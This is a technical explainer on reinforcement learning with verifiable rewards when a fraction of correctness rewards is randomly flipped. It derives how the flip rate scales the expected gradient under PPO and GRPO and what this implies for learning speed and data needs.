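# Random reward flipping in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: how much noise training tolerates, and why

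## Binary correctness rewards and what it means to flip them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model answers mathematics or programming questions, a checker compares each final answer with an answer key or runs the code against unit tests, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second model trained to imitate human ratings, whereas RLVR uses a short program. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to the published training recipe Tülu 3 and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

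In random reward flipping experiments, researchers take a checker they trust, invert a set fraction of its verdicts at random, train a model on the resulting rewards, and measure how much it still learns. Why the model might learn anything at all depends on how a training step uses the reward.

### One training step

In each training step, the model samples a group of G responses to a question from the training set. A response, also called a rollout or completion, is one complete answer, including the reasoning. The checker gives each response its clean reward, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Training then subtracts a baseline, usually the group's mean reward, from this reward to get the response's advantage. Finally, it updates the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

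Suppose two responses in a group of eight are correct. The mean reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the update like this:

Δθ = η · (1/G) · Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

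Here θ stands for the model's weights, η for the learning rate (the size of the step), x for the question, yᵢ for the i-th response and Aᵢ for its advantage. The term π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the model produces this response to this question, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction of weight change that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest, making the response more likely. The update multiplies each response's direction by its advantage, averages the results over the group and moves the weights a small step accordingly. A negative advantage reverses the direction. The reward enters the formula only through Aᵢ, so an experimenter can corrupt the reward without changing anything else in the training program.

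This update is a policy gradient (the "policy" is the model in training), and it follows the gradient of the expected reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives it from the identity that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of the expected reward is therefore the average, over the model's responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability, ∇ log π.

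The same identity explains why subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so any constant times ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's responses. Subtracting such a baseline therefore only reduces how much the gradient varies from one sample to the next. The group mean depends slightly on the response because it includes the response's own reward. Using it multiplies the expected gradient by (G − 1)/G, which is three quarters for a group of four, but does not change its direction.

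### PPO and GRPO

The two algorithms behind most flipping experiments differ in where the baseline comes from. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO's baseline comes from a second, learned function, the critic or value function, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current point onward. With a language model, the critic makes an estimate at every token (a word or piece of a word), so tokens within one response can have different advantages. The critic is typically a network about as large as the language model, and training has to keep both in memory.

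Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it, takes the group's mean reward as the baseline and then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token of a response gets the same advantage. In the group of eight with two correct responses, the standard deviation is about 0.43, so dividing by it changes the advantages from 0.75 and −0.25 to about 1.73 and −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight and makes the size of an update depend on the spread of the rewards training receives, whether or not those rewards are correct. Some later variants of GRPO leave out the division.

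PPO and GRPO can take several update steps on one batch of responses, and both use clipping to discourage large changes. They track the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. Once this ratio rises above a set limit for a token with a positive advantage, or falls below one for a token with a negative advantage (Schulman and colleagues suggest 1.2 and 0.8), moving it further no longer improves the objective. Changes in the harmful direction are not clipped.

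Many setups add a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many adaptations to verifiable rewards switch it off.

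### The flip rate and Youden's index

The clean reward is r, and the reward used in training is r̃. With probability p, the experimenter sets r̃ = 1 − r, so that a 1 becomes a 0 and a 0 becomes a 1; otherwise r̃ = r. The flip rate p is the same for correct and wrong responses. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied this rule to mathematics problems, raising p from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1. Code experiments sometimes reward the share of unit tests that a program passes instead of giving a 1 or 0. Inverting every test result for a response still turns r into 1 − r.

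A flip produces one of two errors. A wrong response that receives the reward is a false positive, and a correct response that goes without it is a false negative. The false-positive rate is the chance that a wrong response gets a 1; the false-negative rate is the chance that a correct response gets a 0. Rad and colleagues combine the two in a number that statisticians know as Youden's index:

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate)

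One can also read J as the probability that a correct response earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong one does. A perfect checker has J = 1. A checker that ignores the answer and tosses a coin has J = 0, whatever the bias of the coin, and one that is always wrong has J = −1. Under random flipping a correct response earns the reward with probability 1 − p and a wrong one with probability p, so

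J = (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

With a flip rate of p, J = 1 − 2p, so J is 0.8 at a flip rate of 0.1, 0.2 at 0.4, and 0 at 0.5. The same factor scales the expected gradient.

J is easy to confuse with the share of rewards that go to correct responses, but the two can differ widely early in training. If a model gets one response in twenty right, roughly as Qwen-2.5-7B did on MATH-500 before training in the experiments of Lv and colleagues, then 50 of 1,000 responses are correct and 950 are wrong. At a flip rate of 0.4, 30 of the correct responses and 380 of the wrong ones are rewarded, so about 93 percent of the rewarded responses are wrong. But a correct response still has a 60 percent chance of a reward and a wrong one only 40 percent, and policy-gradient training uses that difference.

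### Flipping single responses or whole questions

At a given flip rate, rewards can be flipped by response or by question. Response-wise flipping makes a separate random draw for each response. Question-wise flipping makes one draw for the whole group of responses to a question and inverts either all of their rewards or none. Both methods have the same false-positive rate, false-negative rate and J.

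Question-wise and response-wise flips affect a single group differently. Suppose the clean rewards of four responses are 1, 0, 0, 0, which give advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 before normalization. A question-wise flip changes the rewards to 0, 1, 1, 1, and every advantage keeps its size but changes sign. Dividing by the standard deviation does not alter this, because the flip leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A response-wise flip of only the third response changes the rewards to 1, 0, 1, 0. The correct response keeps a positive advantage, but the wrong third response now has the same advantage, and the other two wrong responses have more negative advantages than before.

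Lv and colleagues chose question-wise flipping because they considered response-wise flips too mild to count as real noise. In their view, some correct responses in a group would still earn their reward, so the signal would only become sparser. They did not measure this in the main experiments. They trained with PPO, which takes its baseline from a critic rather than the group, so the exact change of sign in the example does not carry over to their runs. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested question-wise and response-wise flips with GRPO on programming problems, along with flips of individual unit tests.

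### Redrawn flips and wrong answer keys

Training often uses the same questions several times. Plesner and colleagues resample the noise each time a question appears, so a question whose rewards were inverted on one pass will probably have correct rewards on the next. At a flip rate of 0.4, the chance that a question is inverted on three passes in a row is 0.064.

A mistake in the answer key has a different effect from a random flip. If the true answer is 12 and the key has 15, the checker rejects every correct response on every pass and rewards every response that ends in 15. It still correctly gives 0 to all other wrong answers, whereas flipping the whole question would reward all of them. Because the error is the same on every pass, more passes do not average it away, and the model can learn to answer 15.

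Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that the random flips of Lv and colleagues are a poor model of how rewards go wrong, because most checkers in practice are deterministic rules. This is a fair point about realism, since a rule that compares two strings gives the same verdict on the same pair every time. It does not make the results on random flips wrong, but it limits how far they generalize.

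Redrawing may also have mattered little in the runs Zhu and Kang criticize. Lv and colleagues had 57,000 problems and plotted 150 steps with a batch size of 128, or at most 19,200 questions, so a single pass through the data would not have repeated any question. Those flips were random mainly because they were unrelated to the content of the question or the answer.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines noise as random if, once we know whether a response is correct, nothing else about the question or the response helps predict a reward error. Errors are systematic if they also depend on other features of the question or response, such as a keyword or an output format. The false-positive and false-negative rates of random noise stay the same throughout training, while those of systematic errors can change because the model can learn to trigger or avoid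 them.

### Why researchers inject errors on purpose

Checkers make mistakes even when no one deliberately flips rewards. One that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and an audit that Gupta and Joshi cite found that one configuration of a widely used mathematics checker accepted only 53.8 percent of equivalent ways of writing the reference answer. Unit tests cover a limited number of cases, so some faulty programs pass. These natural errors are hard to study experimentally because measuring their rate requires a better checker, and the rate can change as the model's style of answering changes.

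When experimenters inject flips, they choose the flip rate and keep the original verdicts. They can therefore track two scores, which Egashira and colleagues call the verifier reward (the average reward that training receives) and the oracle reward (the average that the correct checker would have given). The oracle reward is the one that matters, and the verifier reward can be a poor guide to it. If a fraction a of the responses is correct and each verdict is flipped with probability p, the average verifier reward is p + (1 − 2p)a. At a flip rate of 0.4, the verifier reward would rise only from 0.41 to 0.55 as a model improved from 5 to 75 percent correct. Experimenters therefore train on the flipped rewards but report accuracy from a clean checker, usually on questions that the model did not train on.

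Even "clean" rewards can contain errors. Plesner and colleagues point out that a program can pass a finite set of tests and still be incorrect. If the clean checker has index J₀, independent flips give a combined index of (1 − 2p)J₀, so the true signal is somewhat weaker than the stated flip rate implies.

The experiments test whether noise changes only the speed of learning or also where it ends, a distinction Rad and colleagues describe as rate or fate. If only the rate changes, a model trained on flipped rewards needs more steps but reaches the accuracy of clean training. If the fate changes, its accuracy levels off lower, or falls, and further training does not repair it. A single score at a fixed number of steps cannot distinguish these outcomes, because a run that is merely slow will also be behind at that point.

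## Why flipping below one half keeps the direction of the expected gradient

The factor 1 − 2p scales the expected gradient, which is the average update over both the random flips and the model's responses. Any single update can still point the wrong way.

### The derivation

Take one response with clean reward r. Training receives r with probability 1 − p and 1 − r with probability p, so the expected observed reward is

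E[r̃ | r] = (1 − p)r + p(1 − r) = p + (1 − 2p)r.

Flipping thus shrinks the gap in expected reward between correct and wrong responses from 1 to 1 − 2p, then adds the constant p to every response's expected reward.

With this expected reward in place of r, the policy gradient for a question x becomes

E[r̃ ∇ log π(y | x)] = p · E[∇ log π(y | x)] + (1 − 2p) · E[r ∇ log π(y | x)].

The first term on the right is zero because ∇ log π averages to zero over the model's own responses. The expected gradient under flipping is therefore the second term, which is the clean gradient times 1 − 2p.

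In practice a baseline removes the constant p even earlier. If r̄ is the clean mean reward of a group, the mean of its flipped rewards is p + (1 − 2p)r̄ on average. Subtracting it gives

E[r̃ᵢ − mean of the group's r̃] = (1 − 2p)(rᵢ − r̄).

This holds for any sampled responses and any group size. The flips within a group need not be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are dependent. Question-wise and response-wise flipping therefore give the same expected advantages, as long as the algorithm does not divide them by the standard deviation. In PPO, a critic trained on flipped rewards learns to predict p + (1 − 2p) × the clean expected reward, so subtracting its estimate also removes p.

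When the flip rate p is below one half, the factor 1 − 2p is positive, so the average update still makes correct responses more likely. At one half, the factor is zero. The reward no longer depends on whether the response is correct, and the updates are random, with no preferred direction. Above one half, the factor is negative, and the average update makes wrong responses more likely. A flip rate of 0.7, for example, is equivalent to inverting every reward and then flipping at a rate of 0.3, which gives a factor of −0.4.

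### A worked example

Suppose the model solves a question 30 percent of the time and each reward is flipped with probability p = 0.2. A correct response earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so the mean reward is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38.

| | Clean | With flips at p = 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected reward, correct response | 1 | 0.8 |
| Expected reward, wrong response | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean reward | 0.3 | 0.38 |
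| Expected advantage, correct response | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Expected advantage, wrong response | −0.3 | −0.18 |

Both advantages are 0.6 times their clean values, matching the factor 1 − 2p. The mean reward rises from 0.3 to 0.38, but this does not change the direction of the update because the baseline rises with it.

Individual comparisons vary widely around these averages. Consider one correct and one wrong response, whose verdicts are flipped independently with probability p = 0.2. With probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, neither verdict flips and the correct response scores higher. With probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, both flip and the wrong response scores higher. In the remaining 32 percent of cases, only one flips and the two responses tie. The difference between 0.64 and 0.04 is 0.6, and in general it is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. An update that uses the group mean as its baseline is a sum of such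 pairwise comparisons, and when p is below one half, correct comparisons are more likely than inverted ones. At p = 0.4, 36 percent of comparisons are correct, 16 percent are inverted and 48 percent are ties.

### Unequal error rates

The same argument covers a checker that accepts wrong responses and rejects correct ones at different rates. Write FP for the false-positive rate and FN for the false-negative rate. A wrong response earns FP on average and a correct one 1 − FN. The clean reward has only two possible values, so a straight line always fits these two averages:

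E[r̃ | r] = FP + (1 − FN − FP)r = FP + J·r.

The baseline removes the constant FP, and the clean gradient is left multiplied by Youden's index J.

With centered advantages, the expected gradient depends on the two error rates only through their sum. For example, suppose a checker has FP = 0.1 and FN = 0.3 on the same question, which is solved 30 percent of the time. Correct responses receive an average reward of 0.7, wrong ones receive 0.1, and the overall mean is 0.28. The expected advantages are therefore 0.42 and −0.18, the same as in the table above.

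A checker can therefore be very poor and still have a positive J. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) turned the scores of several reward models, which are language models trained to score answers, into pass/fail verdicts and measured their error rates. One model accepted 53 percent of wrong programs and rejected 23.3 percent of correct ones, which gives a J of about 0.24. If its errors were random, the expected gradient would keep its direction and about a quarter of its size.

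### What each step assumes

The first line of the derivation uses one constant p for all responses, which is correct when errors are random. If errors depend on a response's format or wording, the false-positive rate differs between wrong responses, and no baseline can remove the difference. Suppose 30 percent of the responses to a question are correct and accepted, 20 percent are wrong but have a format that the checker always accepts, and 50 percent are wrong and rejected. The average false-positive rate is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so J is about 0.71. Despite this high J, training would reinforce the wrong responses in the accepted format along with the correct ones, because the mean reward is 0.5 and both have an advantage of +0.5.

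The factor 1 − 2p can be pulled out of the average over questions only if every question has the same flip rate. El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates vary by question, so each question's gradient has its own factor. If all the factors are positive, every question still pushes the model toward its own correct answers, but questions with cleaner rewards count for more. The total gradient can then point in a different direction from the total without reward errors, especially where progress on one question undoes progress on another. A question with a negative factor pushes the model toward its wrong answers, even if the average J over all questions is high.

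Using the expected reward in place of the actual one is exact only if the update is linear in the reward, so that doubling a reward's deviation from the baseline doubles its effect. Clipping breaks this linearity because the sign of a token's advantage determines which limit applies, and a flip can change that sign. Plesner and colleagues give this as a reason not to apply simple scaling arguments to the full training objective. However, clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because every probability ratio is then 1.

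Linearity also fails when the algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because flips change that standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, centers the rewards but skips the division, so flipping each reward with probability p scales the expected gradient by exactly 1 − 2p.

The factor scales only the part of the update that comes from the reward. A KL penalty does not depend on the reward, so if its coefficient stays the same, it becomes larger relative to the reward gradient when flipping shrinks that gradient.

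### What division by the standard deviation does

Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards it receives, which are the flipped ones. In a large group this number is predictable. Let a be the solve rate, the probability that a response to the question is correct. A share μ = p + (1 − 2p)a of the responses then earns the reward. The standard deviation of the flipped rewards is σ̃ = √(μ(1 − μ)), compared with σ = √(a(1 − a)) for the clean ones. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the factor on the expected gradient becomes

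(1 − 2p) · σ/σ̃,

with J in place of 1 − 2p when the error rates are unequal.

At p = 0.2 and a solve rate of 10 percent, μ is 0.26, σ̃ is about 0.44 and σ is 0.3, so the factor is about 0.41, well below 0.6. The expected advantage of a correct response falls from 3 to about 1.23, and that of a wrong response moves from −0.33 to about −0.14, so both keep their signs. The table gives the factor for other cases.

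| Solve rate | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Without the division, any solve rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The values are symmetric around 50 percent, so a question solved 90 percent of the time has the same factor as one solved 10 percent of the time. The extra loss comes from the randomness of the flips themselves. For independent flips, the variance of the observed rewards splits into two parts:

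σ̃² = (1 − 2p)²σ² + p(1 − p).

The first part is the clean variance after shrinking, and the second is the variance that the flips add. At a solve rate of 10 percent and p = 0.2, the flips add 0.16 of a total variance of about 0.19, so the standard deviation that GRPO divides by comes mostly from the noise. Under symmetric flipping, σ̃ is never smaller than σ, and equals it only when the model solves the question half the time. Dividing by σ̃ therefore never raises the factor above 1 − 2p.

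*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) derives the same expected reward but concludes that the factor 1 − 2p cancels exactly, because GRPO's advantages do not change when every reward in a group is multiplied by the same positive number. It also concludes that only a second-order effect of the added variance remains. The cancellation would be exact if each response received its expected reward, 0.8 or 0.2 in the example. But in training each response receives 0 or 1, so the standard deviation of the rewards does not shrink by a factor of 1 − 2p, and for symmetric flips it does not shrink at all. In the 10 percent case above, the added variance is the larger of the two parts.

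Hou also points to Adam, the optimizer in these runs, which divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so rescaling all gradients equally doesn't change its updates. But that measure includes the random part of the gradient, which flipping does not shrink in proportion to the expected gradient. Adam can therefore restore the size of the steps without restoring the share of each step that points toward correct answers.

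Hou's evidence is two runs of a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, which kept 91 and 106 percent of the accuracy gained with exact rewards when 10 percent of verdicts were flipped. For a question at roughly the model's initial solve rate of 20 percent, the large-group factor on the expected gradient at p = 0.1 is about 0.73. The accuracy results are consistent with this, because the gain after a fixed number of steps does not measure gradient size, and a run with smaller gradients can catch up once the run with exact rewards levels off.

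### Small groups and the weight of each question

Real groups often have only eight or so responses, and their standard deviation varies from draw to draw. The expected gradient still keeps its direction in every group that contains both correct and wrong responses. As before, take one correct and one wrong response with independent flips. When exactly one of them earns the reward, the number of rewarded responses in the group, and hence the standard deviation, has the same distribution whichever one it is. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore scales correct and inverted comparisons by the same average amount, and the correct ones are still more frequent whenever p is below one half.

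In a group of eight responses with two correct, the normalized clean advantages are 1.73 and −0.58. Independent flips at p = 0.2 reduce their expected values to about 0.99 and −0.33, which is 0.57 times the clean values. Question-wise flipping leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so its factor is exactly 0.6.

With random flipping, groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong also contribute to the update. Independent flips reward some of their responses and not others, and dividing by the group's standard deviation turns these differences into advantages of ordinary size. By symmetry, these advantages average to zero over the flips, so they add variance to the updates but do not change the expected direction.

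For a single question, dividing by σ therefore changes the length of the expected gradient but not its direction. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the case without flipping in the same way, treating each algorithm as a choice of weight on every question's gradient. The weight is 1 for plain policy gradients and for GRPO without the division, and 1/σ for standard GRPO.

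Flipping does change the relative weights of different questions. With clean rewards, standard GRPO gives a question solved 1 percent of the time about five times the weight of one solved half the time. With flips at p = 0.2, the weight is 0.6/σ̃, and the ratio falls to about 1.24. The noise keeps σ̃ from approaching zero, so very hard and very easy questions lose most of their extra weight. The summed gradient of a batch can therefore change direction under standard GRPO even when the flip rate is the same for every question, although each question's expected gradient still favors its correct answers.

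### From mislabeled examples to flipped rewards

The factor long predates language-model training and comes from the theory of classification, in which a program learns to sort examples into two classes from labels that may be wrong. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) credits Dana Angluin and Philip Laird with the 1988 introduction of a model in which each label flips independently at a rate below one half.

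In that model, a classifier's error rate measured on flipped labels is p + (1 − 2p) times its true error rate, the same formula as for the expected reward. At p = 0.2, true error rates of 10 and 20 percent become measured rates of 26 and 32 percent. The better classifier still has the lower measured rate, though the difference shrinks to 0.6 times its true size, so with enough data a learner that minimizes the noisy error rate also minimizes the true one.

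Natarajan and colleagues extended this to classes with different flip rates that sum to less than 1. They proved that a suitably weighted error rate on noisy labels equals a constant plus (1 − FN − FP)/2 times the true error rate. Without the weights, unequal flip rates would penalize the two kinds of mistake by different amounts, which can favor the wrong classifier. Policy gradients with centered advantages need no such weights because the reward already measures whether the response is correct, and the two error rates enter only through the constant and J.

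Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They describe the noise with a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true reward, the probability of observing each possible reward. For two reward values, its determinant is (1 − FN)(1 − FP) − FN·FP, which simplifies to J. They mainly aimed to undo the noise when its rates are known, and they proved that one learning algorithm then needs at most on the order of 1/J² times as many samples as it would with true rewards.

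Their experiments used simulated control tasks and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode, and this changes the derivation. If each step's reward can flip, each step adds the constant p, for a total of pT over an episode of T steps. When actions affect how long the episode lasts, this total differs between episodes and no longer cancels. In training with verifiable rewards, a response usually receives a single reward at the end, so the constant does not grow with the response's length.

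The reversal above one half is clear in CartPole, one of these tasks. The player balances a pole on a moving cart and earns +1 per step, up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues changed this reward to −1 with a set probability. At a probability of 0.3, a step is worth +0.4 on average. At 0.7, it is worth −0.4, so the best strategy is to let the pole fall as soon as possible. Five algorithms trained on the uncorrected rewards at 0.7 averaged between 11.8 and 56.6 points out of 200. Q-learning, the simplest of them, averaged 134.9 at 0.3.

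Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to verifiable-reward training in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They modeled the checker as a random channel with separate false-positive and false-negative rates, and used the model to derive corrections for policy-gradient training. El Mansouri and colleagues built directly on Natarajan's work and separated the exact factor J for centered advantages from the extra ratio that standard-deviation normalization introduces.

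Rad and colleagues derived the same factor by treating training as a competition in which kinds of answer with above-average rewards become more common. In their analysis of GRPO, the expected normalized advantage of a correct response exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ̃. Gupta and Joshi's survey identifies J in the language-model papers with the determinant of the confusion matrix in Wang and colleagues' earlier work.

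## What the shrunken gradient predicts about learning speed

The factor 1 − 2p describes a single update. A training run has hundreds or thousands of updates, and each one changes how often the model solves a question, which changes the size of the next update. Rad and colleagues worked out how these updates add up in *Rate or Fate?* (January 2026, later at the machine-learning conference ICML).

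### An equation for the share of wrong answers

The simplest case is one question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The model gives the wrong answer with probability m, so the solve rate is 1 − m. Training adjusts a single number for this question, the log-odds of a wrong answer, z = log(m/(1 − m)).

Raising z slightly raises the log-probability of the wrong answer at a rate of 1 − m and lowers that of the right answer at a rate of m. These rates play the role of ∇ log π in the policy gradient. The model gives the wrong answer with probability m and the right one with probability 1 − m, so the expected change in z per step is

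η · [m(1 − m) · A(wrong) − (1 − m)m · A(right)] = −η · m(1 − m) · [A(right) − A(wrong)],

where η is the learning rate and A(right) and A(wrong) are the expected advantages of the two answers. Under GRPO the difference between them is J/σ̃, where J is Youden's index and σ̃ is the standard deviation of the rewards that training receives. A small change in z changes m by m(1 − m) times as much. Combining the two steps gives

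dm/dt = −η · (J/σ̃) · m²(1 − m)²,

where t counts training steps. The factor m(1 − m) appears twice for different reasons. An update needs both right and wrong responses to compare, and a probability close to 0 or 1 barely moves when its log-odds change. With symmetric flips, learning is therefore fastest at a solve rate of one half.

The sign of J determines the direction in which m moves. If J is positive, m falls toward 0 from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. If J is zero, m does not drift. If J is negative, m rises toward 1 and the model unlearns how to answer the question. For symmetric flips, these cases correspond to p below, at and above one half.

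Real questions allow many different responses, which Rad and colleagues group into "reasoning modes", or recurring ways of reaching an answer. The equation gains a factor that measures how concentrated the right and the wrong responses are on a few modes. As training proceeds, the most common correct mode displaces the other correct ones, while the wrong responses spread more evenly over the wrong modes. Measuring time on a clock whose speed is proportional to (J/σ̃) · m(1 − m) removes J and σ̃ from the equations. As long as J is positive, a model trained with flipped rewards therefore passes through the same sequence of solve rates and mixtures of answers as one trained with clean rewards, but at a different pace.

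Rad and colleagues call this "rate, not fate". The result depends on several assumptions:

- The model must sometimes sample a correct answer. At m = 1 the equation gives no change at all. Close to 1, progress depends on rare events: with a solve rate of 0.1 percent, fewer than one group of eight in a hundred contains a correct response.
- Each question learns on its own. In a language model all questions share the same weights, so progress on one can help or hurt another.
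- Steps are small. Clipping then has only a second-order effect, because the probability ratios stay close to 1.
- Updates equal their averages, as if each group were infinitely large.
- J stays positive throughout training, and there is no KL penalty.

The claim also concerns unlimited training. Their own code experiments stopped after 1,410 steps, and they leave open where those runs would have ended.

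### How much longer training takes

Rad and colleagues also conclude that noise multiplies training time by 1/J, so a run with J = 0.5 needs about twice as many steps. This is exact in their model if the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, because J then multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, dm/dt = −ηJ · m²(1 − m)². At p = 0.2, J is 0.6, so the run takes 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 times as many steps to reach any given solve rate as it would with clean rewards.

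Standard GRPO does divide, and σ̃ depends on both the flip rate and the solve rate. With clean rewards, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), which shrinks as the model approaches a perfect score. Dividing by it amplifies the signal from the few remaining failures, and the error late in training falls as

m ≈ 4/(η²t²).

With flips, the standard deviation cannot fall below √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.4 at p = 0.2. The amplification disappears, and the late error falls as

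m ≈ √(p(1 − p))/(ηJt).

Doubling the number of steps cuts the error to a quarter with clean rewards, but only to a half with flipped rewards. By these formulas, reaching 1 percent error takes 20/η steps with clean rewards and about 67/η steps at p = 0.2, which is 3.3 times as long. For 0.1 percent error, the ratio is 10.5. If flipping slowed learning by a constant factor of 1/J, the ratio would be 1.67 in both cases.

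The two formulas hold only late in training. Integrating the full equation from a solve rate of 50 percent gives the following values for GRPO. "Slowdown" is the number of steps with flips divided by the number with clean rewards.

| Flip rate p | 1/(1 − 2p) | Slowdown to 90% correct | Slowdown to 99% correct | Solve rate when the clean run reaches 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 97% |
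| 0.2 | 1.67 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 95% |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 92% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 6.2 | 13.5 | 83% |
| 0.45 | 10 | 12.4 | 27.3 | 71% |

The last column shows that a large slowdown can easily go unnoticed. At p = 0.2, the flipped run takes almost four times as long as the clean run to reach 99 percent accuracy, but it is only four points behind when the clean run gets there. Learning curves flatten near the top, so closing even a small gap in accuracy can take many more steps.

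Hard questions have the same delays at the start. With symmetric flips, swapping m and 1 − m leaves the equation unchanged, so climbing from 1 to 50 percent correct takes as long as climbing from 50 to 99. At p = 0.2, both climbs take 3.8 times as long as with clean rewards.

When the two error rates differ, learning speed under GRPO no longer depends on J alone. Suppose two checkers both have J = 0.3, but one rejects 70 percent of correct responses and the other accepts 70 percent of wrong responses, with no other errors in either case. At a solve rate of 13 percent, the first rewards about 4 percent of responses and the second about 74 percent. The standard deviations of the rewards, σ̃, are 0.19 and 0.44, so learning is about 2.3 times as fast with the first checker. Late in training, learning is faster with the second checker. Because it never rejects a correct response, its rewards become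 almost uniform once nearly all responses are correct, so σ̃ shrinks again and the policy's error rate falls as 4/(η²Jt²).

Rad and colleagues found false negatives less harmful than false positives in their code runs, and cite the late-time rates as support. But those rates imply that false negatives are more harmful. The early-phase calculation fits these runs better, because their accuracy never rose much above 20 percent.

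### How much data it takes to average out the noise

The equations above describe only the average update. Actual updates scatter around it because each group is a small sample. Rad and colleagues compare this scatter to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population. The scatter shrinks with the square root of the group size, and they estimate that noisy rewards change its size only moderately. So flipping weakens the average push toward correct answers but leaves the scatter about as large.

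Question-wise flipping either keeps or reverses all of a group's advantages, so its effect can be calculated exactly. If the flip probability is p, the mean advantage is 1 − 2p times the clean value, and Plesner and colleagues show that the variance over the flips is 4p(1 − p) times the square of the clean value. At p = 0.4, the mean is 0.2 times the clean value and the variance is 0.96 times its square.

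Suppose a batch has 100 questions, each of which would push the weights equally far in the same direction without flipping. At p = 0.4, about 60 push the right way and 40 the wrong way, for an average net push of 20. The standard deviation of the net push is about 10, so the signal is about twice the noise. With 2,500 questions, the average net push is 500 and the standard deviation is about 49, so the signal is about ten times the noise. Raising the ratio fivefold takes 25 times the data because the signal grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number.

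Training therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2p)² times as much data to make up for a signal that is 1 − 2p times as strong.

| Flip rate p | Signal, 1 − 2p | Steps if only the average matters, 1/(1 − 2p) | Data to average out the noise, 1/(1 − 2p)² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

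The two right-hand columns differ in whether they account for the randomness that accumulates over updates. Suppose a flipped run at p = 0.4 keeps the clean run's learning rate and batch size and trains for five times as many steps. On average it travels as far as the clean run, but it accumulates the randomness of five times as many updates. To travel as far without accumulating more randomness than the clean run, it can cut the learning rate to a fifth and take 25 times as many steps. Alternatively, it can keep the clean run's number of steps, use batches 25 times as large and raise the learning rate fivefold. Both options need 25 times as many responses, which is the same 1/J² dependence as in the sample bound that Wang and colleagues proved. If randomness caused the clean run little trouble, the increase can be closer to five times.

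One way to judge which case applies is the gradient noise scale, which *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses to predict how large a batch is worth using. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) gives it as the variance of single-example gradients divided by the square of the average gradient, with both weighted by the curvature of the loss. Flipping multiplies the squared average gradient by (1 − 2p)² and leaves the variance about the same, so at p = 0.4 the useful batch size should grow about 25-fold. This estimate is rough, since the 2018 paper found that the noise scale predicts the useful batch size only to an order of magnitude, and *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) objects that the method rests on strong assumptions.

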